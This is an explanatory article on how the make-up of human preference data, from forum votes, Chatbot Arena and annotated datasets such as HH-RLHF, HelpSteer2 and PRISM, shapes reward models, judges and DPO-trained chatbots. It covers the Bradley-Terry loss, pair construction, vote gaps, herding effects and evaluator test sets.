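# How the make-up of human preference data shapes reward models and AI evaluators

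## What preference data is and how a model learns to judge from it

Preference data records which of two answers somebody liked better. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some labels come from votes that people cast for their own reasons, on question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange or on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two unnamed chatbots. Other labels come from recruited annotators who follow instructions, or from a language model used in their place.

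Developers use such pairs to build evaluators, which are models that rate answers. One common kind, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. People cannot read and rate every answer that a chatbot writes during its training, so a reward model does it for them, and the chatbot can pick up the tastes of whoever supplied the labels. But every reward model starts out as a general language model that has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so its scores don't come from the labels alone. To explain why an evaluator scores one answer above another, a developer has to work out how much comes from the labels and how much from that earlier training.

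### From predicting text to scoring answers

To train a general language model, developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, and repeat this across the whole body of text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code. Nobody labels this text as good or bad. The trained model continues a text the way such texts usually continue. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany. Instruction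 tuning, a shorter round of next-token training on prompts paired with example replies, gets the model to answer instead. Even then, the probability it gives a sentence reflects what people tend to write rather than what a reader would choose.

To build a reward model, a developer keeps nearly all of this network and replaces its output layer, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WorldPM*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state at the last token. The original output layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The replacement is a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. Training on preference pairs sets the new weights and also adjusts the network underneath. Because the new layer is tiny, the reward model can at first draw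 only distinctions that the base model already represents, such as the one between a sound proof and a faulty one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody labels an answer "4.5". The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing the strength as e to the power r, with r as the score, gives

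$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice somebody actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \ln\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

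A reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. The loss falls to 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer higher by 3, and rises to 3.05 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 70 of them choose A. The dataset then holds 70 pairs with A as the chosen answer and 30 with B. If d is A's lead in score, the average loss is

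$$0.7\,\ln(1+e^{-d}) + 0.3\,\ln(1+e^{d})$$

and it reaches its minimum where the formula's probability for A equals 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At that lead the average loss is 0.61. A reward model that put A ahead by 3 would average 0.95, worse than one that called the answers equal, because each of the 30 dissenting choices would cost it 3.05. Had all 100 people chosen A, no finite lead would be the best one: the loss keeps falling as d grows, and only other pairs or the end of training hold it back.

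Real data has fewer votes per pair than this. Each pair from Chatbot Arena has one visitor's vote, so no single pair can show a 70:30 split. The reward model can learn such proportions only by giving similar scores to similar answers, which in effect pools many people's votes.

The formula also puts every choice on one scale. A 70:30 split might come from 100 people who are all somewhat unsure, or from 70 firm supporters of A and 30 of B, and the fitted lead is 0.85 either way. If 80% of people prefer B to some answer C (a lead of 1.39), the leads add up to 2.23, so the model has to predict that 90% prefer A to C, even if people would actually choose differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". For some purposes the exact probabilities hardly matter. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models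 in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as another way to do this. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but the size of the gaps between scores also matters when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, cite work by Noam Razin and others which found that the spread of a reward model's scores, as well as their accuracy, affects training.

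### Only differences count

Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability in the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So a score of 4.5 on a cooking question and 2.0 on a legal one do not show that the cooking answer is better. Scores may be comparable across prompts in practice, but the loss does not enforce this, and a developer who filters data by keeping every answer above 3.0 is relying on it.

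Features of the answers cancel in the same way. The new output layer computes a weighted sum, so the lead of one answer over another is

$$r_A - r_B = w_1(f_{1A}-f_{1B}) + w_2(f_{2A}-f_{2B}) + \dots$$

where each f is one number in the hidden state and each w its weight. If a feature has the same value in both answers, its term is zero whatever the weight, and the pair gives training no reason to move that weight up or down. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between them, however many people label it.

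A reward model trained on those pairs must still score any answer it is given, and it will give different scores to a secular and a traditional one. The difference may come from the base model, from the random starting values of the new layer, or from another feature that did vary in the pairs and tends to accompany secular writing. It is therefore worth checking whether the pairs allowed annotators to express a leaning before attributing the evaluator's leaning to them.

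### Reward models, judges and DPO

Some evaluators, called judges, are language models that receive the prompt, the answers and a written instruction, and reply in words rather than with only a score. Under a widely copied instruction from the chatbot test MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, the model must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its comparison, and then print a letter for the winner or for a tie. Setting up a judge requires no preference pairs, but the model's developer may have used them earlier to tune it to be a good chatbot. This makes a judge's standards harder to trace to their origin than those of a reward model whose training pairs are on file.

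Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate evaluator. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps: developers fit a reward model to the pairs, and then train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to earn high scores from it. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the version it started from. Rafailov and colleagues worked out which policy would be the best possible one under that penalty, and then solved the equation for the reward:

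$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy's probability for the answer, π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the policy. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy makes the chosen answer 100 times as probable as the reference model did, without changing the rejected answer's probability. The chosen answer's score is then 0.46 higher than the rejected one's, which gives a 61% chance of matching the label.

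DPO therefore fits the same formula to the same kind of pairs, and anything in the data that would have distorted a reward model can distort the policy directly. There is no separate reward model to inspect first, but anyone with both the policy and its reference model can compute the implied scores and test them. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *RM-Bench* and found that DPO models did better on their test than comparable reward models with a scoring layer.

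### A dataset as three choices

Movva and colleagues model the creation of a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities: the probability of drawing a prompt, of getting a particular pair of answers to it, and of getting a particular label given the prompt and answers. Whoever builds a dataset chooses how to carry out each of these steps, deliberately or by default.

The prompts in preference data determine which kinds of requests a reward model learns to judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) drew 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The prompts came in more than 121 languages, but over half were in English, and 2,564 were about mathematics. A mismatch between the reward model's prompts and those used to train a policy can hurt the policy's performance. When Malik and colleagues trained a reward model only on Skywork, a public preference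 collection, and then used it to train a policy on prompts from a different collection, the policy's results dropped sharply.

How answers are paired determines which distinctions a model can learn from them. A rejected answer can come from the same model as the chosen one, from an earlier version of it, from a generator built to mislead, or from a person. Liu and colleagues object to the common practice of building test sets by taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, because an evaluator can then do well by recognising the strong model's style. A model trained on pairs built this way could learn to do the same.

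The labels determine whose preferences the model learns. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who labelled them. Isolating it would require both groups to label the same pairs of answers.

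### The main test sets

To test an evaluator, researchers give it answers whose order they already know and count how often it agrees. Four test sets come up again and again:

- *RewardBench*, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.
- *RewardBench 2*, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them new ones from real chatbot users, and generally asks the evaluator to find the one right answer among four, so that guessing earns 25% instead of 50%.
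- *RM-Bench*, from Liu and colleagues, sets a correct answer against a subtly wrong one, writes each in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting), and compares all nine combinations.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), from Frick and colleagues, combines their 16,038 Arena votes with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a language model.

One item in *RM-Bench* concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the incorrect sentence got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct sentence would beat the short incorrect one about 50% of the time, and the long incorrect answer would beat the correct one 54% of the time.

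Evaluators' scores on different test sets are not comparable. The best evaluator in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results scored 84.1%, while the best in Frick and colleagues' 2024 results agreed with 68.6% of Arena votes. Individual votes are noisy, so even the best possible evaluator will disagree with some of them. If 70% of people would choose A, an evaluator does best by always picking A, which agrees with 70% of voters.

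Whether reward models or judges score higher also depends on the test. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail reward models on these tests. A reward model did lead on *RewardBench 2*, but a judge trained specifically to evaluate responses was only two points behind. On the Arena votes, GPT-4o as a judge (67.7%) scored slightly higher than the best reward model (66.6%). All of these systems are at least a year old, and the margins are too small to support a general rule.

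### Where developers use evaluators

Reward models are used most in training. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's answers as they are generated. A reward model can also label answers for DPO. Frick and colleagues had each reward model score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then took the top answer as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. Training now also uses automatic checks. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that Lambert uses as his main example, most of the reinforcement learning uses problems with verifiable answers, and preference-based reward models are used at a late stage to refine general behaviour.

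Developers also use evaluators to filter training data, to pick the best of several answers before replying to a user (best-of-N sampling), and to rank whole systems. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to its votes to score each chatbot rather than each answer. Tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard replace the voters with a judge. Researchers also rank the judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four answers to each *RewardBench 2* prompt and asks each judge to pick the best.

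Test scores predict how well a reward model will perform in some of these uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with *RewardBench 2* scores. The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and rebuild it on the policy's own base model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. In the most direct test, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a chatbot with DPO, then collected 12,190 new Arena votes on the resulting chatbots. Four of the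 nine rated no higher than the model they had started from. The reward models' accuracy on Arena votes best predicted the chatbots' ratings, while their scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with those ratings. These findings come from only nine runs, all with the same starting model.

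## Turning votes into preference pairs

Each vote on Chatbot Arena compares two answers, whereas a reader on Reddit or Stack Exchange votes for or against one answer at a time, perhaps without reading the others. The site then uses the vote totals to order the answers. To get preference pairs from a forum, a developer has to construct comparisons that no reader made. This involves several choices, each of which affects how far a label reflects the quality of an answer rather than other factors, such as when it was posted.

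### Where the votes come from

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from biology to systems administration. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 905,000 questions from an archived copy of the network, with an average of 3.4 answers per question. They treated the answer with more upvotes as the more useful one.

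Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, contains 385,563 pairs from 18 of them, including askculinary, legaladvice and askhistorians. Each pair has a post with a question and two comments that reply to it directly. The team chose large subreddits where readers value answers for being helpful and answers don't depend entirely on personal experience. A larger version, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas and includes Stack Exchange as well as Reddit.

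Stanford's researchers collected the comments under Reddit's API terms, without a separate agreement. Under those terms, users own what they write, and Reddit grants a revocable licence to copy and display it. The documentation dates from March 2023, so anyone who collects new comments, or trains a commercial model on the old ones, should check Reddit's current terms first. Anyone using Stack Exchange data should check its terms too.

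Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders later formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which did business as LMArena, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026 it shortened the name to Arena. That month, LMArena (2026) announced a funding round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office. A later round, led by Lightspeed and Khosla, raised another $200 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. The company's revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, so newer votes may compare answers from chatbots that developers have already tuned to please Arena's visitors.

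Arena reports more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Neither figure is a count of votes, and outside developers can train only on the votes Arena releases.

### Choosing which answers to pair

A Reddit comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. Suppose one comment appears at nine in the morning and ends with 40 points, and another appears at noon and ends with 25. The first may have won only because it had three more hours of readers, so the pair is useless. If the noon comment had won by 40 to 25, it would have done so despite the late start, and the pair would go in. (One of the numbered selection rules in Stanford's documentation gives the time order backwards. The introduction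 and the data field for the seconds between the two comments both match the rule described here.)

This control has drawbacks. It discards every pair in which the better answer came first. Because the chosen comment is always the later one, a reward model could also learn to reward signs of lateness, such as a reference to what others have already said. The control doesn't equalise exposure either. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit ranks comments by score and by default displays only the top 200. A late comment that collects a few quick votes can therefore stay above an earlier one for the rest of the day.

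Nearly all answers on a forum address the question, so pairs of them can't teach a reward model to prefer relevant answers. Rosset and colleagues therefore added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a related question. They drew these answers in proportion to their upvotes, so that the off-topic answers would look as polished as the on-topic ones and the model would have to compare the content with the question.

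To test the result, they had reward models rank the real answers to new Stack Exchange questions among about 40 answers to related questions. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the top-voted answer. A model scores 100% if that answer always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. A model trained on votes alone scored 31.2%. Adding the off-topic pairs raised this to 64.3% with the same number of training steps.

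On Arena, the site chooses the two chatbots and the visitor supplies the prompt, so the developer can only select among existing pairs.

### Setting a vote gap and a limit per post

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from SHP in which a home baker asks why recipes contain so much sugar. The top comment, with 101 points, explains that sugar balances the richness of the other ingredients. In three more comments, with 15, 14 and 9 points, people mostly say they also cut down the sugar. Leaving aside posting times, these four comments form six pairs. If any lead counts, the pair scored 15 and 14 gets the same label as the pair scored 101 and 9. If the winner needs at least 30% more points, five pairs remain. If it needs twice as many, only the three pairs with the top comment remain.

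Stanford's researchers recommend considering a minimum ratio. On the askculinary data, they tried a minimum of 2 and a limit of five pairs per post. The resulting model was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, despite training on less data. Since they changed the ratio and the limit together, it's unclear which helped. The test labels also came from votes, so the model got better at predicting votes, but not necessarily at recognising good answers. Rosset and colleagues used a looser filter that kept a question if at least one pair of its answers differed by 30%.

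The limit matters because a post with n comments can yield n(n−1)/2 pairs. Three comments yield at most 3 pairs, while 50 comments, the most that SHP takes from one post, yield up to 1,225. Without a limit, a few popular threads could dominate training, and the same comment could appear in up to 49 pairs. Instead of discarding pairs, Rosset and colleagues sampled questions uniformly and put all of a question's pairs into the same training batch. With either method, the pairs from one post should all go into the training set or all into the test set, as they do in SHP. Otherwise the model can get test pairs right by memorizing comments from the training set.

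### Keeping the vote counts

Reducing each pair to "chosen" and "rejected" discards the vote counts. An answer that wins by 30 votes to 10 and one that wins by 3 to 1 both have three quarters of the votes, but 40 votes are much better evidence than 4.

Rosset and colleagues kept the vote ratio but not the total. They trained with a margin loss:

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\right), \qquad \lambda = \log_{10}\frac{v_{\text{chosen}}}{v_{\text{rejected}}}$$

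Here v is an answer's vote count and λ is the lead in score that the model should reach. Once the chosen answer leads by λ, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The logarithm of 3 is about 0.48, so the target lead is the same in both examples. The formula requires both vote counts to be above zero.

Cho and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that takes the total into account. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the share of people who prefer A before seeing any votes. They then update it, treating each vote as an independent choice between A and B, and take the mean:

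$$\hat{p} = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

The constant c sets the strength of the prior and is equivalent to adding c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely initially. The estimate is then 31/42, or 0.74, for 30 votes against 10, and 4/6, or 0.67, for 3 against 1. The two estimates are close, but the first is much more certain. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a majority prefers A is over 99% in the first case and 81% in the second.

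Training uses the estimate instead of the usual label of 1. The optimal margin by which the preferred response outscores the other is then 1.04 for the larger vote and 0.69 for the smaller one.

The estimate fits Reddit only loosely. Cho and colleagues treat each comment's score as votes in a contest between the two, but readers may have upvoted both comments or seen only one. A score of 30 can also mean 29 upvotes and no downvotes, or 129 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Glenski and Weninger also report that in 2014 Reddit replaced its vote totals with a points system that was only partly accurate. Arena has only one vote per pair, so the formula gives every winner the same estimate, 0.67.

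To test whether the vote counts help, Cho and colleagues trained two small language models on SHP using DPO, which trains a policy directly on the pairs. They compared ordinary DPO with two variants, cDPO and VDPO. cDPO gives every label the same fixed chance of being wrong, while VDPO uses the estimate from the vote counts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's answers with its starting model's answers on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

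| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, every label certain | 55.9 | 32.7 |
| cDPO, every label 30% likely to be wrong | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| VDPO, certainty estimated from the votes | 57.1 | 55.4 |

On Pythia, using the vote counts raised ordinary DPO's win rate by only about one point, less than the standard error. The gain on LLaMA was large, but mostly because ordinary DPO had made that model much worse than before. Treating every label as uncertain, without using the counts, recovered most of the loss. The counts also made little difference to a third method, IPO, which aims for a fixed lead. With IPO, LLaMA won 51.9% of comparisons without the counts and 51.7% with them. VDPO was the only one of the three methods in the table that did well on both models, which is some evidence that the counts help. But the results depend heavily on c. At c = 0.3, Pythia's win rate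 fell from 57.1% to 49.1%. Cho and colleagues also compared values of c on the same AlpacaFarm prompts that they used to report the gains.

Vote counts can also introduce unwanted tendencies. In SHP, winning comments with a large vote gap are longer on average than those with a small one, and the policies trained with vote counts wrote longer answers. Still, storing the raw scores and posting times takes almost no space and lets developers change the threshold or formula later without collecting the data again.

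### What a vote measures besides quality

Forum scores are public, so a voter usually knows what earlier voters thought. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether this affects people's votes. Over five months, they randomly gave comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no change. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next viewer of an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Some later voters copied the artificial downvotes while others corrected them, and the effects cancelled out.

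The artificial vote may have caused the rise by drawing in different voters or by changing people's opinions of the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that he and his co-authors found little sign of a change in who voted and concluded that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. If so, 40 votes on a forum contain less information than 40 votes from people who didn't see each other's choices, and the Bayesian estimate above is overconfident.

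An early upvote has a modest average effect on preference pairs. Suppose two equally good comments would both have finished with 20 points, but one gets a lucky early upvote and ends with 25. A rule that accepts any lead labels that comment as better, while a rule that requires twice the score excludes the pair. But some comments gain much more than the average. MIT News reported that comments given an artificial upvote were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. Requiring a minimum ratio won't remove those comments.

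Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and got different results. An artificial upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11%, but they found no reliable gain for comments. An artificial downvote lowered comments' scores by 37.4%. A few comments with enormous scores strongly affect such averages, and the statistical tests gave mixed results for upvoted comments. Different ranking systems may explain part of the contrast. Reddit sorts by score, so a downvote also makes a comment harder to find, whereas the site in the earlier experiment sorted only by time. The Reddit experiment is more relevant to SHP, which consists of Reddit comments. SHP also leaves out comments with a score below 2, so an early downvote may keep a good answer out of the dataset.

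Herding may also vary by subject. MIT News reported that Muchnik and colleagues found it for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or IT. Technical forums might therefore have less herding, though that evidence comes from a single site. Arena avoids this kind of herding because its visitors choose between two answers without seeing how anyone else voted.

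Voters also reward things other than helpfulness. In another SHP example from Cho and colleagues, someone asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. A one-line comment telling the asker to google "human homunculus" has 21 points, while a comment explaining how hair slows heat transfer has 9. The score ratio is above 2, so the pair would pass Stanford's suggested filter, and the Bayesian estimate would give the one-line comment a 69% chance of being preferred. Votes also depend on each subreddit's rules. The moderators of askhistorians expect answers to cite sources, but most subreddits don't, and Stanford's researchers caution that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one.

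The voters are self-selected rather than recruited to represent a wider population. Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and only those who vote affect the labels. Arena has users in 150 countries, but they too chose to spend time comparing chatbots.

### The case for votes

Votes are cheap and plentiful. *SHP-2* draws its 4.8 million pairs from votes people had already cast for their own reasons, and paying annotators to make that many comparisons would be expensive. The questions also come from people who want answers. In one SHP post, a cook who has to take apart ten pounds of raspberries by the weekend asks for a faster method than tweezers. Readers with a similar problem have a reason to care whether an answer works, as do Arena visitors, who judge answers to their own prompts, whereas a hired annotator usually has no use for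 the answer.

Voters also don't work from a developer's instructions. Guidelines can tell annotators to favour thorough answers, for example, and the labels will then partly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the guidelines. Votes avoid this, but it is harder to find out which standards the voters applied.

Forum votes agree fairly well with more careful judgments. Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the most and least upvoted answers to Stack Exchange questions, and the annotators preferred the most upvoted one in 79.1% of 134 pairs, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. These pairs had the widest gaps in upvotes, so agreement on closer pairs is probably lower. Some of the disagreement could also have arisen because the annotators knew less about a technical subject than the people who voted.

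That agreement was measured on answers written by people. Rosset and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of answers written by chatbots, with at least three annotators for each pair. The model trained only on forum votes agreed with the majority of annotators 38.3% of the time, worse than chance. Adding the off-topic pairs did not help. Agreement rose to 66.8% only after they also trained it on pairs that included chatbot-written answers. They had constructed these pairs so that one answer was better supported, more truthful or more thorough than the other.

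## Collecting annotated judgments

Forum votes don't provide judgments of chatbot answers, but developers can recruit people to judge them. The developers then have to decide whom to recruit, what instructions to give, which answers to show and how annotators should record their opinions.

The main public datasets were designed very differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF for its early assistants. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series began with ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons to the second dataset. Two datasets were built to record how preferences differ between people: PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), and Meta's Community Alignment, described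 in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is about safety. UltraFeedback (2023) has a similar format to HelpSteer, but its labels come from AI.

| Dataset | Who judges | What they record | Who wrote the answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | The more helpful (or more harmful) of two answers | Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | About 162,000 comparisons |
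| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI annotators, usually 3–5 per pair | Ratings from 1 to 5, then a choice with its strength | Mostly NVIDIA models | 7,118 comparisons after filtering |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | A slider position from 1 to 100 | 21 models | 68,371 rated answers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | The best of four answers | One model | 233,319 comparisons |
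| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | Separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness | Models from the Llama family | About 167,000 comparisons |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Ratings of four qualities, with written comments | A pool of 17 models, four per prompt | About 256,000 rated answers |

GPT-4 gave all of UltraFeedback's ratings, so the dataset contains no disagreement between people, and its standards come from whatever text and preferences OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

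### Guidelines or free taste

Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful. A worker chatted with a model about any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn, and continued with the more helpful and honest one. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but workers weren't expected to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers for the quality of their conversations, without checking their labels. At the time of that selection, about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data, so the data partly reflects the taste of a small group.

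For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which pushed each conversation toward harm. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have annotators choose the better reply. Anyone who copies the original design has to reverse the labels before training a harmlessness reward model.

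PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators compare two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request can win the first comparison and lose the second. In HH-RLHF, workers make a single choice, and a developer can't tell how they traded one quality off against another. PKU-SafeRLHF also records 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, at £9 an hour. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about personal values and two about something controversial. The participants include samples matched to the British and American censuses, but the group as a whole is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

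Detailed guidelines make it easier to say what a label means. Wang and colleagues, who gave annotators guidelines with examples, also argue that their data is cleaner. They cite earlier tests in which Llama-3-70B models trained on HH-RLHF scored at most 60% on *RewardBench*'s hard chat questions, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. But the answers in HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA made, came from newer models, so the guidelines may explain only part of the gap. The layout of the annotation page may also affect people's choices, though according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers know little about the effect of small changes to it.

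### Which answers annotators see

In PRISM, up to four of the 21 models answer a participant's opening message. The highest-rated model then gives two answers at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less. As a result, PRISM contains little evidence about what people want from a long answer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that even 21 models give people too little variety to choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts with answers selected to express different values. Most of the prompts fell under two contrasts from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts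 in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. A dataset built from such answers has the gap that Movva and colleagues described.

Community Alignment addresses this by asking one model for several answers at once and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". Each answer then makes another of the same kind less likely, an approach called negatively correlated sampling. When four answers were drawn independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models, compared with 60% under the new prompt. For survival values, the rate rose from 30% to 53%.

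To test whether this helps training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues made three versions of PRISM with the same prompts. One kept the original answers from 21 models, one had independent answers from a single Llama model, and one had answers that the Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o labelled which answer better expressed a chosen value, such as traditionalism. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two versions hardly moved towards the chosen value, while those fine-tuned on the jointly written answers beat their starting models about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, the experiment tests whether the pairs contain the distinction, not how well the method captures the preferences of real annotators.

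Answers written to express different values may also differ from what a policy normally produces. Community Alignment partly addresses this by including one ordinary Llama answer among the four in the first turn.

Using many models has another drawback. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on many subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment, then compared the reward models' predictions for each pair of answers when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. On PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each answer was the strongest predictor of how the reward models behaved. People did prefer some of the 21 models to others, so this partly reflects real preferences, but it may also partly reflect the reliance on a model's style that Liu and colleagues warned about.

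One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so that cue is absent. But reward models did much worse there on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result. A developer who changes recruitment partway through should therefore record which round each label came from.

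### Ratings or a forced choice

Kirk and colleagues used a slider because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse, and because a slider records how much better someone finds an answer. But placing a slider takes more thought than picking the best answer, and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences. Annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then had to say which of two answers was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

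The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The correlation would probably be lower if different people had done the two tasks, because these annotators chose between the answers just after rating them. The choices still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had equal helpfulness ratings.

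Annotators chose the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings showed a similar preference for the second answer, so the forced choice didn't cause it. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by randomising the order of the answers.

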